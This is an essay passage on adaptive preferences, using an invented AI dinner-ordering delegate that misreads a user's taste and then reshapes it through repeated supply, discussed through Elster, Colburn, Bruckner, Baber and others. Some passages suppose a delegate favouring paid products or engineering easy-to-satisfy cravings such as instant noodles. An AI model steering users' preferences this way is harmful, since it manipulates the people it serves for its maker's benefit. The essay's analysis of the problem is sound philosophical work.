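# Adaptive preferences formed around what an AI delegate supplies

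## Adaptive preferences and how an AI delegate could form them

An adaptive preference is one shaped by the options a person had, or seemed to have. Philosophers and economists have mostly discussed such preferences in cases of poverty, oppression or bad luck. Someone who cannot get a thing stops wanting it, and it is then unclear how much their new contentment should count. Software that chooses on a person's behalf raises the same problem in a milder setting, where nobody has taken anything away.

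In an invented example, Ines lets an AI system order her dinners. She likes Ethiopian food best and eats Thai food now and then. In the first weeks, she happens to order Thai several times while a colleague is visiting, and the system wrongly infers that she prefers it. It orders Thai for a year. The food is good and Ines has no complaints. At the end of the year, she says that she is content and prefers Thai to Ethiopian. If the system had inferred her preference correctly, she would probably still prefer Ethiopian.

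An AI delegate is an AI system that chooses or acts for one person, guided by a personal preference model, which is a learned estimate of how much that person likes or wants each option. A delegate is one kind of value learner, which is any system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words and then acts to satisfy those wants.

Companies already sell delegates that do part of this job, especially in shopping. In June 2026 the grocery service Instacart began rolling out an assistant that puts together a personalised cart from a conversation with the shopper (PYMNTS, *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders*, 2026). Its competitor Gopuff added one that predicts the customer's next order (PYMNTS, *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order*, 2026). Amazon's shopping agent, which reached Canada in November, can fill a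 cart and buy essential products (MobileSyrup, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*, 2026). Other companies are preparing agents that find the goods, pay and place the order within a spending limit set by the user (Punjabi Jagran, *AI ਸ਼ਾਪਿੰਗ ਏਜੰਟਸ ਦੀ ਐਂਟਰੀ*, 2026). In December Instacart started testing advertisements inside its assistant Clementine (PYMNTS, *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine*, 2026). Advertising gives a delegate's maker a reason unrelated to the customer's taste to favour one product over another.

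### The fox and Elster's question

The standard illustration of adaptive preferences is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, which La Fontaine retold in French verse. A hungry fox sees ripe grapes high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off declaring that they are sour. La Fontaine ends by asking whether that wasn't better than complaining.

The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to argue against all varieties of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare. He did so first in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) and then in the title chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if "a process that preempts the choice" may have shaped those wants. Suppose somebody proposes to keep the fox away from the grapes for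 good. A utilitarian who consults the fox's preferences will find no welfare loss, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get them, so using his preferences to justify the exclusion would mean justifying it by one of its own effects.

The maker of Ines's delegate could likewise cite her high ratings as proof that Thai was the right choice, but a year of Thai may have produced those ratings.

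Elster's question is a challenge for anyone who holds the preference satisfaction view, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that the world matches the person's preferences. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference that something be so as satisfied just when it is so, whether or not the person knows about it or feels anything. So one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it, or by changing the preference to fit the world. A delegate that sends Thai until Ines wants Thai has done some of the latter, though nobody planned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few philosophers defend the view for just any preference, though a number defend refined versions. Much of the disagreement about Ines is over which refinements, if any, would exclude her taste for Thai.

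### Four histories behind one taste

A record of Ines's year would include some three hundred Thai dinners, good ratings and a sincere statement that she prefers Thai. At least four histories fit that record. Elster distinguished them in a classification of preference changes, which Mongin (1991) restates and criticises in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*.

In one history, Ines reacts like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. She comes to believe, wrongly, that no Ethiopian restaurant delivers to her street. She misses the food for a few weeks, then starts telling friends that injera, the fermented flatbread served with the stews, was always too sour for her anyway. This is adaptation in Elster's sense. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes it as an unconscious change explained by the person's beliefs about what is unavailable,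 rather than by anything about the options themselves. Adaptation of this kind tends to overshoot, and Ines now disparages Ethiopian food more than she needed to in order to be at peace without it. It also reverses quickly. If she received a menu from an Ethiopian restaurant that delivered to her, she would order that evening. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that this happens because the person still has the desire beneath the scorn, and so gives up the scorn easily once the object is within reach.

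Alternatively, Ines may have learned something. Before the delegate, she knew Thai food only as the noodles from one mediocre takeaway. Over the year she tries good southern curries and north-eastern salads and comes to love them. Her preference is now based on qualities of the food itself, and an Ethiopian menu through the door would not undo it. Breakey leaves this kind of learning off his list of the ways circumstances bend preferences, and most people would call it an improvement. But a preference is a comparison, in this case between Thai and Ethiopian food, and Ines has learned nothing new about Ethiopian food.

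Ines's preference could instead come from habit. In that case, she has discovered nothing in particular about Thai food. She is just used to having it for dinner, and anything else would now feel like an interruption. If the delegate had sent Korean food for a year, she would say she prefers Korean. Mongin notes that habit and learning can both be hard to reverse and that they look alike from the outside. His example is a farmer who once worked in the city and returns, full of nostalgia, to the countryside. The farmer's return doesn't show whether he knows which life is better from having tried both or is simply hooked on the one he grew up with.

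In the remaining history, Ines changes her tastes on purpose. She notices in February that the delegate keeps sending Thai, decides that correcting it is not worth the trouble, and tries to enjoy what it sends. She reads up on the dishes and stops comparing them with what she used to eat. Elster calls this character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own wants to fit what one can have, and he models it on the Stoic and Buddhist disciplines. The change is driven by a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. Elster regarded character planning as compatible with a person's autonomy and adaptation as a threat to it, so on his account, whether the change threatens Ines's autonomy depends on which of the two she went through.

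We can't separate the good histories from the bad ones by asking whether Ines noticed what was happening to her, for a reason Colburn gives. Hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone deciding to have them, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Ines probably learned most of what she knows about Thai food without noticing, too.

A preference can also have more than one of these histories. Mongin mentions a soldier who asks to go to the front. He commits himself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself bound to the mast, but he may also hope that the fighting will make him braver. Ines could likewise have signed up with the delegate hoping it would push her out of a rut. Her taste for Thai food would then be partly something she arranged and partly something that happened to her.

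To tell the histories apart, we would mostly need to know what Ines would do in situations that never came up, which a log of Thai orders doesn't show. For example, we would need to know what she would choose if Ethiopian food reappeared, what she would have done if a third cuisine had filled the year, or what she would have said if someone had asked her in March why she was enjoying her dinner.

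### How the loop runs

None of these histories requires a delegate. People have always grown fond of what their town's restaurants happened to serve. But a delegate also watches the person's reactions and uses them to make its next choice, creating a feedback loop. For Ines, the loop runs as follows.

1. The delegate forms an estimate. From a few early orders it puts Thai above Ethiopian. The evidence is thin and the gap is small.
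2. It picks. A simple delegate sends whatever has the highest estimated liking, so a tiny lead is enough to win every evening. Ines does not get slightly more Thai than Ethiopian; she gets Thai.
3. The pick decides what she is exposed to. The supplied options, meaning those that the delegate delivers or shows, shrink to one cuisine, while the options she could have had stay as wide as before.
4. Her liking changes. Through habit, learning or some blend of processes, Thai food rises in her estimation.
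5. She gives feedback. She finishes the meals, rates them well and cancels nothing. All of this concerns Thai food, since no Ethiopian dinner ever arrives for her to rate.
6. The estimate firms up. The delegate now has hundreds of observations that agree with its first guess, and it picks Thai again with more confidence.

Part of this problem would arise even if Ines's tastes never changed. A delegate that sends only Thai food cannot find out that she would have enjoyed Ethiopian more, and she will keep giving decent Thai dinners decent ratings. This is an ordinary failure to gather evidence, which the delegate can fix by occasionally sending something else.

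The change in liking adds a stranger problem, because it makes the delegate's mistaken estimate true without anyone correcting it. The estimate that Ines prefers Thai was false in January but is true by December. An engineer who then checked the model against Ines's own honest report would find it accurate and might well judge the year a success. Sending her an Ethiopian dinner in December would not necessarily expose the original error either, because her preferences have changed since the delegate made it.

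No step in the loop requires anyone to intend to change Ines. The delegate can try only to satisfy the preferences she has each evening and still change them over the year. But a commercial motive could enter at the start. If a Thai chain had paid for the small early lead, the rest of the loop would run the same way, and the chain would end up with a customer who sincerely prefers its food.

The loop can also break. Elster's classification includes counteradaptive preferences, in which people come to want what they don't have. His example is a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris. Ines might be sick of green curry by March, in which case her ratings would fall and the delegate would try something else. The account therefore assumes that repeated supply tends to raise liking, or at least doesn't lower it, which may be true of only some goods.

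### Where Ines differs from the fox

Elster's fox is an awkward model for Ines, partly because the fox believes the grapes are out of reach, while Ines knows she could order Ethiopian food any evening by typing a word into the app. Mongin, who complains that Elster is not strict enough on this point, distinguishes preferences that depend on what a person can get from preferences that depend on the person's present situation. The fox's preferences depend on what he can get, but if Ines fell into a habit, hers depend on what she has been eating lately, since what she can get never changed.

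Ines also had no distress to defend herself against. On Elster's account, as Ingrid Robeyns summarises it in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptation is a defence against the distress of wanting something one cannot have.

The fox lowers his opinion of what he cannot have, while Ines mainly raises her opinion of what she gets. *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jiminez and Jost, 2002) pairs these two reactions and cites work on how people adjust to second-best outcomes by thinking better of the status quo as well as worse of the alternatives. But Elster associated raising one's opinion of accessible options with deliberate character planning, and Ines planned nothing in the ordinary version of her story, so she falls between his categories. Mongin adds a technical worry that standard utility theory, which has no absolute zero point, has trouble distinguishing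 a higher opinion of Thai food from a lower opinion of Ethiopian, since Thai comes out ahead either way.

Taken strictly, Elster's definition probably leaves Ines out. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whom Breakey counts among the few recent defenders of adaptive preferences, uses the term more broadly. He includes new preferences that people form in response to their feasible options as well as changes to existing ones, and he allows for people valuing feasible options more as well as infeasible ones less. This may let Ines in if "feasible" can mean whatever the delegate puts in front of her, though that is a real stretch. Bruckner considers another philosopher, Ann Levey, who loves meatloaf because she grew up on her mother's excellent meatloaf, but he does not count hers as an adaptive preference. Levey herself would count any preference that forms in response to past choices and available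 options, which would easily include Ines's.

Economists use the term in a way that fits someone who uses a delegate even better. Von Weizsäcker's *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?* treats preferences as adaptive when past consumption influences them, often by making people value the status quo above the alternatives. This requires only a history of consuming one thing and not another, which a delegate supplies, without any barrier, frustration or self-deception.

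Because of this mismatch, an objection to the fox's preference that rests on his fooling himself about the grapes does not apply to Ines, who believes nothing false about Ethiopian food. Robeyns, writing about research on poverty, warns against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none, and the warning applies with more force to Ines, who is content and has a good dinner. Elster's question still applies, however, because it concerns only whether what was on offer shaped the want that is now supposed to justify the offer, and in Ines's case it did.

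Three main views differ on what this means for Ines. The first is that tonight's Thai dinner serves her because she prefers it, however she came to prefer it. The second is that the taste is not fully her own, because the delegate's supply explains it in a way that bypassed her judgement, so satisfying it counts for less. The third is that she can be worse off than she would have been even though she is satisfied, because how well someone's life goes depends on more than whether it matches their preferences.

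## The view that a satisfied taste counts, whatever formed it

On this view, the way Ines came to prefer Thai food may give her grounds to complain about the company, but it doesn't change how good tonight's dinner is for her.

The simplest argument for this view starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's claim, quoted in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive, if rational and aware. Heathwood adds that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. In December, a green curry attracts Ines more than an Ethiopian stew does. If a benefit must connect with what attracts her, then presumably her current tastes count, since she will eat the dinner with those tastes and not the ones she had in January.

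### Every taste came from somewhere

An outside cause isn't enough by itself to discredit a taste, so it isn't enough to object that the delegate produced it. Suppose Ines first came to love Ethiopian food because there was a cheap Ethiopian restaurant under her first flat. She didn't choose that taste any more than she chose the one the delegate later produced. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a taste, it would discredit both of hers, along with nearly everything else that anybody likes, and hardly anyone would accept that.

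I think most people would agree that this argument is sound, but it leaves open the possibility that some kinds of outside cause do discredit a taste. Colburn, for example, thinks that preferences formed through covert influences are defective. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with them.

A preference may count even if its cause was plainly bad. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her athletic talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. As an adult, free of her parents, Amy loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Stopping her from playing would harm her and would be a poor way to make up for what her parents did. Ines's history is much milder than Amy's, so if Amy's love of tennis counts, it is hard to see why Ines's taste for curry wouldn't.

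Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). He thinks it is a mistake to focus on adaptation, as philosophers often do when they treat adaptive preferences as exceptions to the rule that preferences matter and revise their theories of the good to deal with them. We can test this by imagining that Ines has a twin with the same tastes, who ate the same dinners but chose each one from a full menu. If tonight's curry is as good for Ines as for her twin, the delegate's role makes no difference to its value. If the curry is bad for Ines because a year of salty takeaway has raised her blood pressure, it is bad for her twin for the same reason. A critic could insist that Ines has a grievance her twin lacks. That may be true, but tonight's dinner can still be good for Ines even if she has a grievance about last year.

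### Ines's own appraisal as the test

A defender of adaptive preferences need not respect every one. The fox's contempt for the grapes looks irrational to nearly everyone, so the defender needs some way to separate it from the acceptable cases. According to Breakey, Bruckner proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously.

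The argument behind the test has two premises. One is that a preference gives a person a genuine reason to act when she identifies with it and with her reasons for holding it. The other is that people would identify with many of the preferences their circumstances gave them. It follows that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. The test is hypothetical, so people don't fail it just because they have never examined their tastes in food.

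The test gives different results for Ines's possible histories. If she learned to love southern curries, she would endorse her taste without hesitation. If she set out in February to enjoy whatever arrived, she has more or less endorsed it already. If she wrongly believed that no Ethiopian restaurant delivered to her street, she would drop her scorn for injera as soon as she learned that one did. If her taste came from habit, the result is unclear, because she might only shrug and say that Thai is fine, which may not count as an endorsement.

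A lot depends on what Ines knows when she reflects. Her approval means little if she knows nothing about how the year went, but nobody could take the test if it required knowing every fact about every cuisine. A reasonable middle course is to show her the order history, explain that the delegate misread a few orders from the week her colleague visited, and ask whether she wants to carry on. She might laugh and order the basil chicken, or she might be annoyed and ask for her old dinners back, and either answer would count under Bruckner's test.

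### Baber's reply to Nussbaum

The preference satisfaction view has had to answer much harsher cases than a year of takeaway. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judges how well people live by a list of central human capabilities, met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. Her argument against the view goes roughly like this:

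1. If a good life consists in satisfied preferences, then people who prefer their conditions to the alternatives are not badly off.
2. Poverty had led these women to prefer their conditions, or at least to stop preferring better ones.
3. They were badly off all the same.
4. So a good life does not consist in satisfied preferences.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, agrees that the women were badly off but argues that they still preferred clean water and had only stopped craving it. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with the relevant information, and it can persist after the craving has gone. Jayamma, another woman in Nussbaum's work, hauls bricks for starvation wages and doesn't waste energy resenting it, but Baber thinks she would readily take a better job. The fox, too, would most like to have the grapes,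 but he would rather go without them in peace than pine for them. Being at peace is the best he can do while the grapes are out of reach, but he would be better off with them.

Baber also objects to the argument's inference that someone who gets what she prefers is well off. A woman may stay in an abusive marriage because she prefers it to homelessness, and she may be right that homelessness would be worse, but she is still badly off. So although the view implies that Thai food is better for Ines than Ethiopian food, it doesn't imply that her dinners are good.

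This defence helps the preference satisfaction view more than it helps Ines's delegate. Suppose she would order Ethiopian food the evening a menu came through the door. On Baber's account, she preferred Ethiopian food all year, and the delegate served her badly even though it received high ratings. Thai food becomes better for her only if her disposition to choose has actually changed.

Baber accepts that such changes happen, and gives the example of a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. Some of the hostages defended their captors afterwards, and one later befriended a robber and his family. Unlike the fox, the hostages didn't readily take the chance to escape. Baber considers cases like this rare, and argues from this that poor women seldom come to prefer poverty. But changing someone's favourite dinner probably takes much less than making a hostage fond of her captor, so the rarity of cases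 like Stockholm is weak evidence about Ines.

Baber would not ask whether the changes in Ines's tastes were autonomous, because on this account autonomy has value only as a means to getting what one prefers. Baber even suggests that the fox's self-deception may be a better strategy than Elster's character planning, because it takes less effort.

### Actual wants and idealised ones

Many defenders of the preference satisfaction view count only the preferences a person would have under better conditions, usually with full information. Fumagalli recently defended theories of this kind in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. The restriction handles Heathwood's case of a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he probably wouldn't want the pie.

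But someone could use the same device to dismiss Ines's taste for Thai food. An idealised Ines, with vivid memories of both cuisines and no habits, might want Ethiopian food. The theory would then imply that Ethiopian food is what's good for the real Ines, whatever she says.

Subjectivism about well-being is the view that something contributes to a person's well-being to the extent that she has a favourable attitude toward it. Most subjectivists count only the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions, partly because people adapt to oppression. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Stéphane Lemaire argues that it is a mistake to use autonomy, or any other ideal condition, to erase or replace the attitudes people actually have. He also argues that subjectivism without such conditions can explain why the well-being of people who have adapted isn't limited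 to what they now favour. If he is right, adaptive preferences are a reason for subjectivists to leave out ideal conditions.

Part of the motive is a worry about paternalism. In his earlier *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, Lemaire requires that a theory of well-being not be implicitly paternalist, though he allows criticism of a person's actual attitudes from that person's own perspective. A delegate that overruled Ines's stated taste in favour of what a better Ines would want would be a clear case of such paternalism.

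Heathwood also raises a practical difficulty, which he takes from the philosopher James Griffin. If Griffin knew caviar as a connoisseur does, he might want it. But he doesn't like it now, so giving him some wouldn't benefit him. He may need the connoisseur's education to get anything out of it. Similarly, if the December Ines were sent an Ethiopian dinner because an idealised Ines would want it, the dinner might not benefit her.

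A theory that counts people's actual desires, without idealising them, can still advise against eating the cherry pie. Heathwood points out that eating it can be good in itself for the man who craves it but bad for him overall, because the allergic reaction will frustrate his many other desires, such as not feeling sick. Ines's dinners could likewise be bad for her overall if they cost too much or kept her from eating with friends, because they would then frustrate other desires of her own.

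### The ancient advice

The case so far is that an adapted taste is no worse than any other. Breakey goes further, arguing that adapting is sometimes wise. He calls the process Hellenistic Adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to hold desires that are unlikely to be fulfilled or that require too much sacrifice to pursue. Dropping such a desire spares a person disappointment, anxiety about things beyond her control, the discomfort of wanting, and conflict with her other aims. Unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, a person who adapts in this way doesn't come to believe anything false.

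Breakey also thinks that adapting one's preferences can be autonomous without the long self-training the Stoics had in mind. Someone who tells herself to make the best of a situation, or who burns her old photographs after a break-up, is already shaping her own ends.

The advice fits Ines if she set out to enjoy the curry, but not if she just fell into a habit. Breakey allows the process to be largely unconscious, but he requires the person to be aware on some level that she isn't getting what she wants, and to be dissatisfied about it, so his account doesn't cover Ines if she was content all along.

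One of the ancient reasons may even count against relying on a delegate. The Stoic Epictetus warned that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master. Ines has stopped wanting something that was easy to get and now wants what one company's software sends her. If the company closes or raises its prices, she will mind more than she would have a year ago.

Breakey also argues that an adapted preference gives a person a real reason to consent to or refuse what is done to her, but is a poor basis for deciding which opportunities other people should have. This partly answers Elster. Ines's December preference is a good reason to send her Thai tonight, but it would be a bad reason for the company to drop Ethiopian restaurants from the app, since other customers have not spent a year learning to do without them.

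### Before the year and after it

One can argue from transformative experience that Ines may be well served now even if the year was a mistake. A transformative experience, usually illustrated by having a child, changes what a person cares about, so that she will judge her life afterwards by standards she doesn't yet have. It can leave her with adaptive preferences, and what she then prefers can be better for the person she has become than the alternatives. Yet her earlier self may have been better off taking another path. Both claims fit Amy's life, since tennis is good for her as an adult, but as a child she had every reason to want an ordinary childhood.

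Suppose that in January Ines's enjoyment of an Ethiopian dinner would be about 8 out of 10 and of a Thai dinner about 6, and that by December the scores have swapped. Suppose also that her liking for Thai rose steadily, and that with an accurate delegate Ethiopian would have stayed at 8. The accurate delegate would have given her an 8 every evening. The actual one gave her Thai dinners, which rose from 6 to 8 and averaged 7, so over three hundred dinners she got about three hundred fewer points of enjoyment. Tonight, however, Thai gives her 8, and switching back to Ethiopian would give her 6.

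In January, Ines had good reason to want a different year, but by December she has good reason to want the Thai dinners to continue. These preferences are consistent, and she could ask for a refund and still order Thai food. Anyone who asks whether Thai food is good for her has to specify whether they mean the next dinner or the whole plan.

Heathwood discusses a similar case that also favours the wants a person has when the time comes to act. A man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but dreads it as the day approaches. It seems to be in his interest to stay on the ground, however long he held the old desire. But if he would then spend years regretting that he didn't jump, perhaps he should have forced himself to. Later wants can therefore count too, and if Ines will keep preferring Thai, her later wants are also a reason to choose the curry.

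In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) argues that economics can judge whether a person's life has improved overall even if the standard changes with her tastes. He defines an improvement sequence as a chain of changes, each of which the person welcomes by the tastes she has at that point. If her tastes are adaptive in his sense, meaning that she leans toward what she is used to, and also meet a few technical conditions, these chains never run in a circle. There is then a function *V* that doesn't shift with her tastes, where *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) means that she can get from *x* to *y* by such a chain. Elster's man who always longs for the other city doesn't have adaptive tastes in this sense, so he could welcome every move and keep ending up where he started.

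The result doesn't vindicate the delegate, because Ines never welcomed the first step. The switch from Ethiopian to Thai made things worse by her January tastes, and switching back would make things worse by her December tastes, so neither switch on its own belongs in an improvement sequence.

### A delegate that makes people easy to please

If satisfying a taste counts no matter what formed it, a delegate could do well by giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy. For example, it might get Ines to crave one brand of instant noodles and then keep her supplied with them.

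The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the problem with a case, discussed by Heathwood, in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty of the drug. If satisfying a strong desire always makes your life go better, you should accept, but Parfit thought few people would.

Defenders of the view could count only the desires that people want to have, which would exclude the addiction, but Heathwood objects that this would also leave out animals and people who never think about their desires. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it, but not everyone has those either. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects truly appeal to the person, not mere urges to go and get something. This seems right about the drug, which may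 hold no real appeal for the addict, but it wouldn't exclude Ines's desire for the noodles if she truly loves them.

Baber replies differently, by distinguishing improving a life from adjusting to it. Baber has given up bread and strong cheese to stay slim, and no longer yearns for them, but would still be better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton. Suppressing the craving satisfied a preference for peace of mind but left the preference for cheese unsatisfied. So a delegate that merely quietened its users' cravings would satisfy only some of their preferences. But this reply depends on Baber still preferring cheese. If a delegate had replaced that preference altogether, no preference would be left unsatisfied.

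The better reply, and I think the only one that covers the noodles, is to judge the plan by the preferences Ines had before it started. In January she would have refused to become someone who lives on instant noodles, just as most people would refuse Parfit's injection. Someone who holds the view can therefore condemn the plan and still think that noodles are the right dinner for her once it has worked. This reply needs an earlier preference, which a child whose tastes a delegate shaped from the start might never have had.

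### When the appraisal has adapted too

Bruckner's test relies on Ines's own judgement, and a year of Thai food may have changed her judgement as well as her taste. She may now think that a proper dinner is light, sharp and ready in twenty minutes. If she examines her taste by those standards, she will approve of it. Critics make the same point about endorsement in general, that a person's higher-order preferences can adapt too.

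One reply is that the objection rules out too much. Ines's circumstances also shaped her January standards, perhaps through the restaurant under her flat, and nobody proposes to discard those. If she had to discard every standard her circumstances shaped, she would have none left to judge with.

Another reply is that a year of dinners changes only some of her standards. Ines also cares about her health, her money, her evenings with friends and not being a customer a company can steer. The delegate's orders have probably barely changed these concerns, and she can use them to judge her taste for Thai. This reply would be weaker if the delegate also chose her news and music, because it would have helped shape more of the standards she judges by.

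Breakey makes the test harder to pass by adding that the adaptation must be accurate and informed. His example, from Epictetus, is of young women who learn that men value them only for giving pleasure, and who then put their hopes in adorning themselves. They have adapted to what they take to be their best chance of happiness, without knowing what else could make them happy. Breakey expects people to endorse informed adaptation, but not adaptation that rests on such ignorance. For Ines, being informed would probably mean eating Ethiopian food again more than once, since a single dinner after a year away might only seem strange. If she still chose the curry after a few weeks of both, a defender of this view would see no reason to send her anything else.

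## The view that such a taste is not the person's own

Suppose Ines has gone back to Ethiopian food for a few weeks, eaten both cuisines, and still chosen the curry. A critic could accept that she will enjoy it tonight but deny that the taste is her own. On this view, a preference has authority because it reflects what the person has decided for herself to care about. If something else produced the preference without her judgement, her high ratings, and even her instruction to keep the dinners coming, give the delegate less reason to keep ordering curry than they seem to. Nobody's tastes are free of outside influence, so the critic has to say which influences remove that authority.

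### Autonomy as what is left over

Elster objected to the fox's adaptation partly because it undermines autonomy, but he found autonomy hard to define. He described it as being for desires what judgement is for beliefs. A belief is in good order if the person formed it by judging the evidence soundly, and desires ought to have some comparable standard. According to Colburn, Elster tried pointing to people who seem to control how their desires form, and then tried counting only desires that someone deliberately chose, acquired or modified, but neither approach satisfied him. He settled for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning what is left after removing the desires produced by a short list of irrational processes.

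Colburn argues that Elster's account is circular. Adaptation is on the list because it undermines autonomy, but autonomy is what remains once we remove everything on the list, so the account can't explain what is wrong with adaptation. This matters for Ines because her taste may have come from repetition alone, and the account gives no way to decide whether repetition belongs on the list.

One of Elster's remarks looks more promising. He wrote that a person's second-order preferences shape her wants in character planning, while drives shape them in adaptation. This suggests that he could borrow a theory that explains autonomy mainly in terms of second-order preferences.

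### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt gave the model for such a theory in 1971. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that he didn't. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he doesn't accept as his own. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. On this account, Ines's taste is a problem only if she would disown it on reflection. Bruckner's test is similar, but he uses it to pick out preferences worth pursuing, however the person acquired them.

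Marilyn Friedman objected that a person's upbringing can shape her second-order preferences too. She imagined a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. The woman strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she didn't have such disobedient preferences. Dworkin's theory implies that she would be more autonomous if she suppressed her preference not to wash the dishes. Friedman thought she might be more autonomous if she acted on it and revised her wish to be obedient.

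Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to an independent-minded woman. If so, Elster's remark about drives does not separate the two processes, because the woman's second-order preference would be shaping her wants, as in character planning, even though adaptation had produced that preference.

The same could be true of Ines, whose year of deliveries may have changed her standards as well as her taste. If she has become proud of not being fussy about food, then by Frankfurt's test her occasional longing for injera is not her own. Colburn thinks that philosophers who keep repairing the test to handle such cases have not answered the more basic question of why a person's higher-order attitudes should have any special authority.

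### Colburn's two conditions

Colburn starts instead from Joseph Raz's picture of an autonomous person as part author of her own life. Such a person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. Colburn holds that she decides for herself to the extent that she meets two conditions:

- **Endorsement.** If she reflected on what to pursue in her life, she would judge some things to be valuable.
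- **Independence.** Her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit how far we can say she is deciding for herself.

The endorsement condition requires only that a person be disposed to endorse her choice. Colburn describes a woman gifted at both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without weighing the two careers. She knew what else she could have done and could explain her choice if asked, so she has endorsed it implicitly.

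As it stands, the independence condition mostly restates the problem. Dworkin listed hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence as threats to independence, but admitted he had no general account of what made them threats. Colburn answers that they are covert. An influence on a preference is covert if the person is unaware of it and it would no longer explain her preference if she were aware of it. Colburn claims that independence requires freedom from covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything more.

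He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval the audience wants ice cream. If asked why, they would probably talk about how good ice cream is, but an observer who knew about the frames would disregard that explanation. If somebody then tells the audience about the frames, some may come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Others may find their own reasons for having an ice cream, which will then help to explain why they want one. In both cases, we can no longer explain a sincere preference just by citing the frames.

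The fox's preference fails in the same way. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't keep saying so if he knew that he thought them sour only because he couldn't reach them. Someone engaged in character planning, by contrast, knows why her wants are changing, and they keep changing for that reason.

Colburn even allows a character planner to use covert methods. She might hire an expert at secretly changing people's preferences, because she would be aware of her decision to do so even if she weren't aware of the expert's techniques. This would cover the version of the story in which Ines signed up hoping that the delegate would get her out of a rut.

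### Telling Ines how it happened

To apply Colburn's test to Ines, we imagine telling her where her taste came from and then ask whether that origin would still explain why she has it.

Suppose Ines's taste for green curry came from familiarity. Bovens (2021) observes in *Self-Management* that tastes tend to shift with exposure, and that someone who learns to like dry white wine this way hasn't found reasons for liking it. If we told Ines that she likes green curry because she has eaten it a hundred times, she might answer that she came to like coffee the same way. She would go on liking curry, and repetition would still explain why. She never thought about this influence all year, but it wasn't covert, because it didn't depend on her not knowing about it.

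Suppose instead that her liking depended on a belief about the delegate. She noticed that it kept sending Thai, assumed it had worked out her true taste from her data, and began to think of herself as someone who loves Thai food, which made her enjoy the dinners more. If she then learns that the delegate had only misread a few orders from the week her colleague visited, her liking may collapse. The delegate's first guess could support her liking only while she believed it was an insight, so the influence was covert on Colburn's test.

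She might also keep the taste for new reasons, like the people in the cinema who find their own reasons for wanting ice cream. She might decide that she loves the lime and the heat, regardless of the software's assessment. Her taste would then be better grounded than it was before she found out. We therefore need to know what sustains a taste after such a discovery, as well as whether it survives.

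The result of Colburn's test therefore depends on how a preference formed. If Ines learned to love southern curries, the qualities of the food explain her taste, and knowing this would not weaken it. If she scorns injera only because she believes nobody will deliver it, her scorn fails the test, as the fox's does.

The test may also count too many ordinary mistakes as covert influences. Suppose Ines orders a dish because a misprinted menu lists it as free of peanuts. The misprint helps to explain her preference, and it wouldn't if she knew about it, but most people would say that she still decided autonomously, though on bad information. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. If Taylor is right, then in the case where Ines trusted the delegate's insight,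 she was mistaken but her choices were still her own.

Colburn could reply that her mistake was unlike the misprint because it was about her own tastes and helped produce the liking she thought the delegate had discovered. This seems to be a real difference, but the definition of covert influence doesn't mention it, so he would have to add to the definition to use it.

### Bovens on preferences and the reasons behind them

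Another way to tell sour grapes from character planning is by the preferences a person ends up with. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves her with a coherent structure of preferences. On Colburn's summary, someone with sour grapes changes her preference between particular options without reasoning about which kinds of thing are desirable. In a typical case of character planning, the person can also adjust her reasons for that preference.

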